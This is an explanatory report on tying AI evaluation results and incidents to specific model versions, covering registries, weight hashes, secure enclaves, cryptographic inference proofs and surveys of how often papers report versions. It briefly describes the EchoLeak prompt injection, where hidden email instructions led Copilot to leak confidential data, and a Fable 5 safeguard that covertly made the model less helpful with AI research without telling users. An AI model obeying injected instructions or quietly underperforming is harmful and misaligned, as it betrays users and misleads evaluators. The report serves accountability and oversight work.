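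The New York portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reported that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services runs it, and that large developers of the most advanced models must register by 1 January 2027. The law, in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a company to give its names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, and to renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change materially or the model changes owner. The state will publish a list of the companies.

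None of those required details identifies a model, so a company could replace its model every week without changing its statement. However, the law also requires the statement to contain all the information the office requires, so the office might be able to ask for a list of versions without new legislation.

Private companies have come closer to version-level identifiers. Replicate, which hosts models for other developers, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any of the other 15 companies they examined. An evaluator who saves the hash can later check that Replicate is still offering the same version. But the hash identifies the version only on Replicate. If the same weights were also on Hugging Face, they would have an unrelated commit ID, and a search for one identifier wouldn't find records that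 quoted the other.

### Cost, frequent updates and what counts as a new version

McKernon and colleagues accept that a demanding registry could slow developers and discourage them from complying. They would ask mainly for information that developers already have, and they rule out licences and compulsory safety standards. Their registry would still cover architecture, training data, computing power and security, and companies regard some of this information as trade secrets. An identifier needs only the few facts in Alder's entry, and companies announce most of these when they release a model.

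Developers also track versions for their own purposes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes how they move trained models into registries such as Hugging Face Hub and MLflow, which manage versions and their readiness for use. A developer could program this software to send each new entry to the public registry. The public registry would still need staff, and one way to pay them is to divide the running costs among the developers covered, as New York's law does.

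McKernon and colleagues would keep costs down further by excluding most models. They set their example thresholds, including 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, so that no model released before January 2024 would qualify. That makes sense for a registry of the most dangerous models, but less capable models also give bad medical advice and appear in thousands of evaluations. A registry meant to connect tests with incidents would need to let developers of smaller models register too, at least voluntarily.

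Frequent updates are a reasonable worry. McKernon and colleagues note that GPT-3 was originally a family of eight models and that at least fifty have since shared the name. They propose requiring a full submission only when a new version exceeds the best earlier one in its family by about 20% in size, training computation, amount of data or some dangerous ability. For smaller updates, the developer would report only the new version's name. Developers would also check their entries twice a year, and a model released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family.

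An identifier is enough to attribute results and incidents to a model version. The agreeable GPT-4o of April 2025 would probably have fallen well below the 20% threshold, but an entry with only a code and two dates would have let people link their complaints to it. The number of entries would also be manageable, since the registry would gain 468 a year if each of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study released a new version every week. Fine-tuned copies are far more numerous, so the registry would probably have to make registration voluntary for most of them or issue their codes automatically.

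McKernon and colleagues, however, want each family's entry to describe mainly its most capable versions, so a reader could mistake the strongest version's test results for results that apply to the whole family. To prevent this, the entry would need to give the version code next to every score.

The hardest objection is that developers would decide what counts as a new version. They might keep the same identifier after updating a model that had passed an audit, to avoid questions about whether the audit still applied, or seek a new identifier for a model with many reported incidents, to distance it from that record. Links between versions would solve much of the second problem, because anyone who looked up the new identifier would also find the old one and its incidents.

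For the first problem, the registry needs a rule that leaves little room for judgement. The simplest is that any change to the weights requires a new code, however small its effect. This rule would apply to developers and to companies that host their models. For example, Together AI and Groq both offer OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI discloses how many bits it uses for the weights. If Groq had reduced the weights' precision, its copy would need its own code.

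Abraham and Bucknall propose a different approach, based mainly on a model's behaviour. A large change in the model's abilities, or in how often it refuses requests, would require new safety tests. A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt or a filter would require a public notice. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. They also warn that a company could keep its model's answers to the test prompts steady while its behaviour changed elsewhere.

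Their thresholds would suit decisions about when to repeat a safety test, because retesting after every small change would be expensive, but they are less suitable for deciding when to issue a code. Nobody can know at the time of an update whether it will cause incidents, and if the old and new weights share a code, investigators can't later tell which records belong to which version. A registry could therefore issue a code for every change to the weights and let regulators decide which changes need new tests.

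Even the simple rule depends on the developer's honesty. If Alder changed Finch's weights and kept returning MV-2041, the registry and the university might not notice. Penalties might discourage this, and Hadfield and colleagues want substantial ones for deceptive disclosures, but a regulator would first have to detect the change. Supporters of cryptographic proof want to let outsiders check the link between a code and a set of weights.

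## The case for results provably tied to a model's weights

An identifier such as MV-2041 reliably ties a result to a model only if somebody can check that the tested weights are the registered ones. If Alder, the developer in the invented example, tested a stronger model and reported the score under MV-2041, the registry entry would look the same. Customers have a similar problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a provider advertising a model with 70 billion weights might, deliberately or by mistake, serve the 8-billion version under the same name.

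### Models that anyone can download

Checking the weights is easy for downloadable models. The registry entry lists a hash of the weight files. An evaluator downloads the files, hashes them, checks that the hash matches the registry's, and publishes it with the score. A reader can then do the same and rerun the test, which is necessary because a dishonest evaluator could hash one model and test another. The reader's score may differ slightly, since software and hardware affect the output, but a large gap would be suspicious.

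Michaelov and colleagues argue for open weights because a provider can change a closed model without changing its name. Research on a model assumes that its past answers are evidence of how a model with the same name will behave in future. Users of a closed model can't check that assumption, whereas downloaded weights stay fixed. They conclude that a closed model is good enough to show that some AI system can do a task, or to produce a solution that people can verify, such as a mathematical proof. A closed model is suitable "only in principle" for measuring how well a model performs, if the provider solves the versioning problem. They would let reviewers reject a paper that draws conclusions from closed models without dealing with such problems, whereas Baltes and colleagues advise only a minor revision for a missing version.

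Developers can still replace or remove downloadable files. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model, and to keep a copy if they can.

They also consider the versioning problem solved when a researcher pays a company to run an open model. That seems too optimistic, because the researcher can't hash the files on the company's computers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of commercial services that offered the same open model at different stated precisions. Its test, which used only the services' answers, distinguished the two services perfectly for one Qwen model but only somewhat better than chance for a DeepSeek model. The cause is unclear because the services may have differed in more than precision, but a researcher who cited only the model's name would have missed the difference.

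### Why the answers alone are not enough

Outsiders can also test a closed service statistically by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a provider's system prompt can make such tests falsely indicate that the company has swapped models. Its own test is based on a model's choice of tools, and it detected the mismatch in all 630 pairs of models in the experiment.

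But these tests need many responses, and an incident often involves only one. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), if a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model, no single response reveals it. Closed models can also be hard to test because outsiders may have no trusted copy for comparison.

### From a commitment to a signed result

A commitment lets Alder prove things about Finch's weights without publishing them. The full process would work like this:

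1. Alder computes the commitment, and the registry publishes it in the entry for MV-2041.
2. An auditor publishes a hash of the test questions and scoring code, so nobody can substitute easier questions later.
3. Alder and the auditor run the test in a way that ties the answers to the committed weights.
4. They publish a file containing the commitment, the test's hash and the score, with a signature or proof that covers all three.
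5. A reader checks the signature or proof, then compares the commitment with the registry entry and the test's hash with the auditor's.

If Alder had tested other weights, the commitments in the last step wouldn't match. The third step is the difficult one, because something has to guarantee that the committed weights were the ones that ran. Researchers have tried to guarantee this with both secure hardware and mathematical proof.

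Michaelov and colleagues want three things from closed providers. Either method could provide one of them, a trustworthy assurance about the version, but not another, continued access to old versions. After Alder retired Finch, readers could still check a proven score, but they couldn't test Finch on new questions.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The chip can sign an attestation identifying the software it loaded. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the attestation covers the software present at launch. Weights often arrive later. For the attestation to identify the model as well as the program, the software has to hash the weights and include the hash in what the chip signs.

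Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that ties results to a model's weights by running the test in a secure enclave. The enclave creates an encryption key and attests to it. The developer encrypts the model with this key, and the auditor encrypts the test with it. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with signed hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer can't train the model on the questions because they are hidden from it.

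The researchers tested the system on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in the enclave cost $5.80 and would take about 15 hours at the measured speed. An ordinary graphics chip (GPU) did the same work for $0.12 in about eight minutes. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive, mostly because Amazon's enclaves ran on general-purpose processors. A similar processor without the enclave cost $2.61, and the paper's headline figure of 21.7 is the ratio of that cost to the GPU's.

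Limited memory also forced Schnabl and colleagues to store the weights at 4 bits. This version scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the GPU, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. Their system can quantize a model inside the enclave and attest that the 4-bit copy came from a particular original, which comparing hashes can't show. A registry could use this attestation to link copies to their parents. But the attestation doesn't show that the copy performs as well as the original, and the 7.5-point gap is a good reason to keep their scores separate.

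Newer hardware has removed some of these limits. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that secure GPUs couldn't yet work together on one model, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips now can. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that a complete attestation of a system with an Nvidia H200 GPU took about 1.2 seconds, so the attestation itself adds little time to a long test.

The main weakness is that everyone has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then expose the weights and the test questions.

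The software can fail too. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes November 2026 attacks on two companies that run models in enclaves. Phala had left the breached server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the attacker ran malicious code through a flaw in software inside the enclave. An attestation can correctly identify a program with a serious security hole, so somebody also has to review the code. Miller knew of only one professional audit of the software behind these services.

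### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a file that lets anyone check that weights matching the commitment produced a particular output from a particular input. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", the file reveals nothing else about the weights.

South, Camuto and colleagues applied this to test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). Their software converts a model into a list of equations that describe its calculations. The developer runs the test as usual, then generates a proof for each answer showing that the equations hold for the hidden weights. Each proof includes a hash of the weights, so a reader can check that the same model gave every answer and then calculate the score. To keep the answers private, the developer can add another proof that reveals only the total.

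At the time, this was far too slow for commercial models. The largest language model tested, a version of nanoGPT, had 250,000 weights, and proving a single token took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes. At that speed, a test with 500 one-token answers would take 16 days on one machine, and Phi-3-mini has about 15,000 times as many weights.

Proofs have since become much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company's researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

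Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute and then covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving a response takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing it. FlashProve's developers also wrote computer-checked proofs that the protocol is secure, but they don't promise that the running code matches the protocol exactly.

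*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a rival system and describes FlashProve's limits. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time. By default, it proves only the next token, and only if that token is the model's first choice. This is enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, but not for an essay. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard.

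Sable proves whole replies, including the random choices a model makes when it doesn't always pick the most probable token. A 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B takes 92.5 seconds to prove and costs 6.4 cents, so a test with 500 such requests would cost about $32 and take 13 hours on one GPU. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. It is therefore better suited to open models, whose commitments anyone can recompute from the downloaded files. A registry could check an entry itself by recomputing the commitment.

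| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | 46 minutes for one token | 0.7 MB | 2.7 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion weights | 6.5 minutes for one run | 0.2 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |

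The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a much faster method. That method commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, but each proof is a spot check that covers only one path through the network.

Neither FlashProve nor Sable proves results for exactly the model that customers normally use. Commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions can slightly change the result. The proof systems need exact results, so they convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same token first as the original 86.3% of the time. On two Qwen3 models, the conversion changed the scores on two standard tests by less than two points. That may be close enough for many purposes, but strictly speaking the proven score belongs to the converted model.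 If a registry required a new code for every change to the weights, the converted model would need its own.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the conversion by checking random samples of the provider's ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. The check would catch a company that had switched to a cheaper model altogether, but it is too loose to certify a test score. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

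### What a proven score leaves open

A valid proof shows that the committed weights produced this score on this test, but not that customers get the same weights. Alder could commit to an excellent model, prove its score and then serve a cheaper one. South and colleagues acknowledge this and say that users would need a further proof for the answers they receive.

A proof also doesn't show that the test was any good. South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If Finch had been trained on the test questions, Alder could produce a valid proof of a meaningless score. Alder could also test ten candidate versions, or run one version ten times with different random choices, and publish only the best result. Requiring Alder to register each run before it started would make such selective reporting harder to hide.

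### Tying an incident to the committed weights

Suppose Finch gives a hospital a dangerous answer. Proof of Finch's test score doesn't show which weights produced that answer, so the hospital needs separate evidence linking the answer to specific weights.

The easiest kind to provide is a signed receipt. Alder would send a short record with every response, containing the time, the identifier MV-2041, and hashes of the request and the answer. Alder would sign the whole record, so nobody could alter it later without invalidating the signature. *AEX* (2026) proposes adding signed receipts to existing APIs, and *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) presents a working prototype that stores them in a ledger the provider can add to but not change. The prototype is for checking bills, but a similar ledger could help investigators.

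A receipt doesn't prove which weights Alder used, as *AEX* states. Song objects that a receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. That is true, but receipts would still be valuable because Alder would have to name the version before anyone knew that the answer was harmful, and couldn't change its claim afterwards. If other evidence showed that the receipt was false, the hospital would have a false statement signed by Alder.

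Secure hardware can provide stronger receipts. In the system that Schnabl and colleagues designed, the enclave attests to each response, linking the model's hash to the prompt, the answer and the model's test score. In their example, a self-driving car's operator proves in court that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed an audit. According to Miller, auditors can use public logs of attestations to check which code ran on a given day. He also reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing enclaves for private use of its models. These enclaves are meant to protect customers' data, so they would help with attribution only if the attestations also covered the weights.

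The hospital could also challenge Alder to prove that the committed weights can produce the answer. South and colleagues propose such challenges because proving only the disputed answers costs far less than proving every response. At Sable's prices, one proof would cost a few cents. Alder would need to have kept the weights, the complete input and a record of any random choices.

The result of a challenge could be hard to interpret. Song points out that an honest provider may fail because its ordinary software sometimes gives a different answer from the whole-number version. A pass can also be inconclusive. If the dangerous answer was simply "yes", MV-2041 and MV-2058 might both be able to produce it, and Alder could choose which one to blame. A receipt from the time of the answer would prevent that, so challenges and receipts work best together.

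| Evidence | What it would show | Whom the hospital has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt signed by Alder | Alder named MV-2041 when it sent the answer | Alder |
| Attestation for the response | Weights with this hash produced the answer in an enclave | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the code |
| Proof after a challenge | The committed weights can produce this answer from this input | Whoever checked the proof software |

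The input in a challenge would include any system prompt, which the hospital may never have seen. Song proposes that providers commit to hidden prompts along with the weights, whereas the receipts in *AEX* don't rule out a hidden prompt. If a software company had put Finch into the hospital's system with an instruction never to recommend emergency care, a proof could correctly identify MV-2041 even though the instruction caused the dangerous answer.

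## The case for recording the whole deployed system

Several real failures resemble the hospital example. In each, the company said the cause was a prompt, a setting or a server, not the model's weights. People who want to record the whole deployed system argue that a code like MV-2041 would have correctly identified the model in each case without explaining the failure.

### Two failures of Grok

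On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes xAI's explanation that someone had changed the bot's prompt without permission at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The behaviour lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI reversed the change and said someone had circumvented its review process for prompts.

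If xAI's account is right, a weights-level identifier would have been the same before, during and after the incident. It would have let an investigator rule out new weights as the cause, but not find the actual cause. The prompt was also specific to the bot on X, so other products built on the same weights presumably behaved normally. A search for the identifier would still have linked those products to the bot's replies.

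In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Elon Musk, xAI's owner, first said that it had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds like a fault in the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's fuller account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI traced the behaviour to three of them. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

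The cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to the statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), so a weights-level identifier would have stayed the same in July too. That could have helped users rule out a new model, which they had reason to suspect because Musk had announced a significant improvement to Grok a few days earlier. But it wouldn't have led anyone to the three instructions.

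After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, but Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the published history didn't include the line about offending people. Staff updated that history by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

### Faults in Anthropic's servers and products

In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the problem, gives dates for two bugs. One affected some Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3.

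Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs and attributes all the reported problems to infrastructure. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one request misrouted.

A weights-level identifier would have been the same for a normal answer and a degraded one, even if Claude gave them a second apart. At the average rates, a researcher who sent Sonnet 4 500 questions would have had about 4 misrouted in early August and about 80 in the worst hour. Recording the access route would have been more informative, because Anthropic serves Claude through its own API, Amazon and Google, on several kinds of chip, and the faults did not affect every platform equally.

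Claude Code had a different set of problems in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product. The company lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. A bug then repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Finally, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers. The weights did not change, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes. Together, these changes put the same Opus 4.6 weights through five altered or restored configurations in 47 days:

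| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Bug deleting earlier reasoning | New length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 26 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March to 7 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7 to 10 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10 to 16 April | High | No | No |
| 16 to 20 April | High | No | Yes |

The API was unaffected, so someone who tested Opus 4.6 through it on 1 April could have published an accurate score that didn't apply to Claude Code. Anthropic's own tests initially missed the problems too. When the company later ran a broader set, one test showed a 3% drop caused by the length limit for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Recording Claude Code's version number would have helped, because release 2.1.101, for example, fixed the reasoning bug.

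### When another model answers

The model named in an evaluation or incident report may not have produced the answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for possible misuse. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it told users each time. But if a user's incident report gave only the product's name, an investigator might examine Fable's weights for a mistake Opus made.

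The same launch included Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. The classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking. A registry of weights would give both products the same identifier, so anyone who looked it up to learn whether the public could use the model for hacking would find two correct but opposite results.

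Outside evaluators encountered the routing immediately. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded each switch in a log event separate from the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which tasks Opus had done. Most evaluators used the API, where a flagged request produced a refusal unless they had enabled the fallback to Opus.

Suppose the classifiers flag 20 questions in a 100-question test. Fable answers 72 of the other 80 correctly, and Opus would answer 12 of the flagged ones correctly. The score is 84% if Opus answers the flagged questions, 72% if refusals count as wrong, and 90% if the evaluator leaves the flagged questions out. An evaluator could publish any of the three as the score of "Claude Fable 5".

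With automatic fallback to another model, Anthropic's API returns the name of the model that answered. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the institute's testing framework, saves that name for every answer. Automatic fallback works only on Anthropic's own API, so the same test run through Amazon or Google would produce refusals where Anthropic's API might return answers from Opus.

Evaluators also need to record the date, because the arrangement has changed since the launch. Anthropic now sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 but still sends requests about offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. Its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user's attached document could cause the switch. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists permitted substitutes for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 too.

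Even recording the name of the model that answered may not be enough. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted a passage from Fable 5's safety documentation about a further safeguard, which made the model less effective at helping to build advanced language models without notifying the user. The next day, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reported that Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Until then, someone who tested Fable's skill at AI research could have recorded the right weights and name and still have underestimated the model.

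### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, gives the most detailed list of what an investigation requires. The list separates what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep and provide on request. An agent is an AI system that acts on its own, for example by browsing websites or buying things. Scaffolding is the code that connects an agent's model to prompts and tools.

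| Subject | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Model and system | The exact version of each, with links to public documentation | Change logs for each new model version, covering training, scaffolding and other components |
| Settings | Temperature, random seeds and other details that aren't sensitive | A way to run the same version in the same environment |
| Activity | Relevant logs, with private information removed | Complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
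| Tools | Each tool's name, version and permitted actions | What the agent did with the tool and what the tool returned |

Change logs help investigators judge whether a recent update introduced the fault, and logs for each component help them find where it occurred. In July 2025, for instance, a log of the text that Grok's scaffolding sent to the model would have contained the old instructions, regardless of what xAI had published.

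Ezell and colleagues apply the list to EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the recipient doing anything. Copilot's scaffolding neither filtered out the email nor stopped the data from leaving. Its language model may have treated the instructions as the user's, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The public advisories don't contain enough information to decide between these explanations. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and the history of Copilot's defences. The model's version would help them repeat the attack, but it wouldn't show them the model's input.

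Complete logs take up storage and contain private conversations, and companies often delete them after a short time. It therefore matters a great deal who holds them when an incident comes to light.

### The registry's reply

Supporters of a registry can accept all of this and still want the identifier. Ezell and colleagues themselves say that reconstructing an incident requires the exact model and system version. xAI's staff found the three harmful instructions by testing Grok with different instructions. Repeating those tests on other weights might give different results, since a different model might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler. In that sense, the weights were part of the cause even though they hadn't changed.

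A record of prompts can also miss a change in the model. In early 2025, xAI altered Grok's prompt so that it would stop naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation, then reversed the change. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes April tests in which Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism, although xAI said the prompt was the same. The Decoder suggested that xAI might have trained the model further or adjusted its output in some other way. A version identifier would have helped to distinguish between these possibilities. The overly agreeable GPT-4o of April 2025 is a clearer example, because OpenAI attributed that behaviour to changes in the model's training.

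The explanations for the Grok and Claude failures also come from the companies. A company may prefer to blame an employee or some old code, because a fault in the model would be harder to fix and would affect more customers. Outsiders could not check xAI's statement that the July failure was independent of the model. An identifier backed by an attestation would at least have let them check whether the weights had changed.

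### How an accurate version can misdirect blame

The reply works only if people treat the version as one field among several. If it is the only technical detail in a record, they may take it for the cause. Suppose Finch's original weights, MV-2041, run in both the hospital's system and a tutoring app. The hospital's system, which is instructed never to recommend emergency care, has 9 incidents in 1 million conversations, and the app has 1 in 9 million. A search for MV-2041 would find 10 incidents in 10 million conversations, or 1 per million.

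A school might then reject the tutoring app for a rival whose model has 0.5 incidents per million, although the app's rate is only about 0.11. The hospital might replace Finch but give the new model the same instruction, so patients would remain at risk and Alder would get the blame.

Without the model version, the hospital couldn't tell whether the instruction was harmful with every model or only with Finch. A precise version code might still do more damage than a blank field, because it looks like the result of an investigation and could discourage further questions, whereas a blank field shows readers that something is missing. This worry is plausible, but it is a better reason to add fields than to leave out the version.

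### A record that holds both

A short record could include the version and system configuration without publishing private conversations. The middle column below shows an invented entry for the hospital's incident.

| Field | Entry | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Time and response ID | 3 June, 14:06 UTC, r-58813 | Anthropic's server faults |
| Model requested | "finch" | Answers from Opus under Fable's name |
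| Model that answered | MV-2041 | Answers from Opus under Fable's name |
| Product and version | Ward Assistant 3.2 | The Claude Code reasoning bug |
| Access route | Alder's API | Differences between Claude's platforms |
| System prompt | Hash of the text, which the software company keeps | Both Grok incidents |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, medium effort | Claude Code's lower default effort |
| Tools and filters | Patient-record search 1.4, safety filter on | EchoLeak and Fable's hidden safeguard |
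| Cause | Not yet established | Blaming the weights too early |

An evaluation record could use the same fields except the last, and a researcher could fill in the settings once for a whole test. An investigator could use the hash to check the prompt that the software company provides. Many systems insert the date or the user's name into the prompt, which would keep changing the hash, so the company should hash only the fixed part and log the rest.

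The software has to create these entries when it sends the request. If staff typed them in later from a list of approved prompts, they could repeat the error in xAI's published history by recording what the company meant to run rather than what it actually ran.

Automatic entries can still miss a fault that the provider doesn't know about. During Anthropic's server problems, a user's record of a misrouted request would have contained the right model, prompt and settings, because none of those had changed. So the record also needs the exact time and the response ID. Once the company had found the bug, it could have used those details to look up which server had handled the request, if it still had the log.

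## How often published evaluations identify the model tested

Most published evaluations don't identify the model version, let alone the prompts, filters and settings around it. Nearly all papers name a model, but researchers who checked for an exact version usually found that fewer than 30% of papers gave one. Their surveys cover different fields and use different criteria, and most of the surveyed papers appeared between 2022 and 2024.

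### Medical research

Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, reviewed 137 studies of chatbots that summarise medical evidence or give health advice, 135 of which tested ChatGPT. They searched three databases on 27 October 2023, so most of the studies come from ChatGPT's first year. Only one study fully described the model's version. Thirty-six described none of the model's characteristics, and the other 100 gave some details but too few to identify it. Neither MI-CLEAR-LLM nor TRIPOD-LLM, the medical checklists that ask for this information, existed at the time.

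Reporting was somewhat better in radiology. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 studies that appeared between 30 November 2022 and 31 December 2024. Every study named its model, but only 68 (27.6%) gave the exact version and 88 (35.8%) gave the date of access. At least 90 studies must therefore have given neither, which leaves readers little chance of working out which version the researchers used.

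Suh and colleagues also compared studies from before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM came out. The share that gave the version rose from 26.6% to 28.7%, and the share that gave the access date fell from 37.1% to 34.4%. Neither change was statistically significant. The only clear change was a fall in the share that published their full prompts, from 51.6% to 30.3%.

This is weak evidence that checklists don't work. The later studies appeared within about five months of TRIPOD-LLM, so testing for many of them had probably finished before it was published. MI-CLEAR-LLM came out even later, in September 2024. The samples are also small, at about 120 studies per group, so the figures are compatible with anything from a 9-point fall in version reporting to a 13-point rise.

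In *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a looser test, counting studies that gave either the model version or the date of access. Of the 30 studies they reviewed, all comparing models with clinicians, 18 did. Their table lists only dates, and six of the 18 entries are no more precise than a month. For example, one team tested GPT-4 from March to July 2023, and OpenAI introduced a new GPT-4 snapshot that June.

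At least one entry must be wrong, because it pairs GPT-4o with an access date of December 2023, five months before OpenAI launched that model. The mistake could be in the original study or in the review, but either way the date doesn't help identify the version.

Researchers in 24 of these 30 studies used the model through its official website, where the version is hardest to establish. *Current Landscape and Future Directions Regarding Generative Large Language Models*, a review of research on stroke care, found that authors often treated a chat product such as ChatGPT as if it were the underlying model. Some authors who used an API described their access as "static version use", although the provider could have changed the model without telling them.

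### What missing versions do to reviews

A review that combines several studies can't recover details that the original researchers left out. Zhang (2026) raised this problem in *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter about a review of language models in mental health care. The review combined four results under "GPT-4" and four under "GPT-3.5", and reported that GPT-4 detected the conditions studied better. Zhang objected that "GPT-4" had referred to several snapshots during the period, so the combined result might not describe any model that a clinician could use.

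In *Authors' Reply* (Johnson, Leung and Chan, 2026), three researchers, including two of the review's authors, rejected Zhang's claim that the review had not collected testing dates. The review's appendix has a date field for every study and snapshot names for several, and the reviewers wrote "not explicitly reported" where a study gave no date. But the three researchers agreed that the combined figure is an average across closely related models and doesn't show that GPT-4 is better than GPT-3.5.

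Zhang also suggested using publication dates to rule out later versions. A paper from September 2023 can't have tested a snapshot released that November, but it could have tested any earlier snapshot that was available during the research.

### Security and software engineering

A survey by Evertz and colleagues suggests that computer scientists are no more careful than other researchers about reporting model versions. It covered 72 papers on language models and security from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, and two reviewers read each paper. Of these, 53 papers (74%) gave too little detail to identify the models, and 9 more gave too little for part of their work. At most 10 papers gave enough detail throughout.

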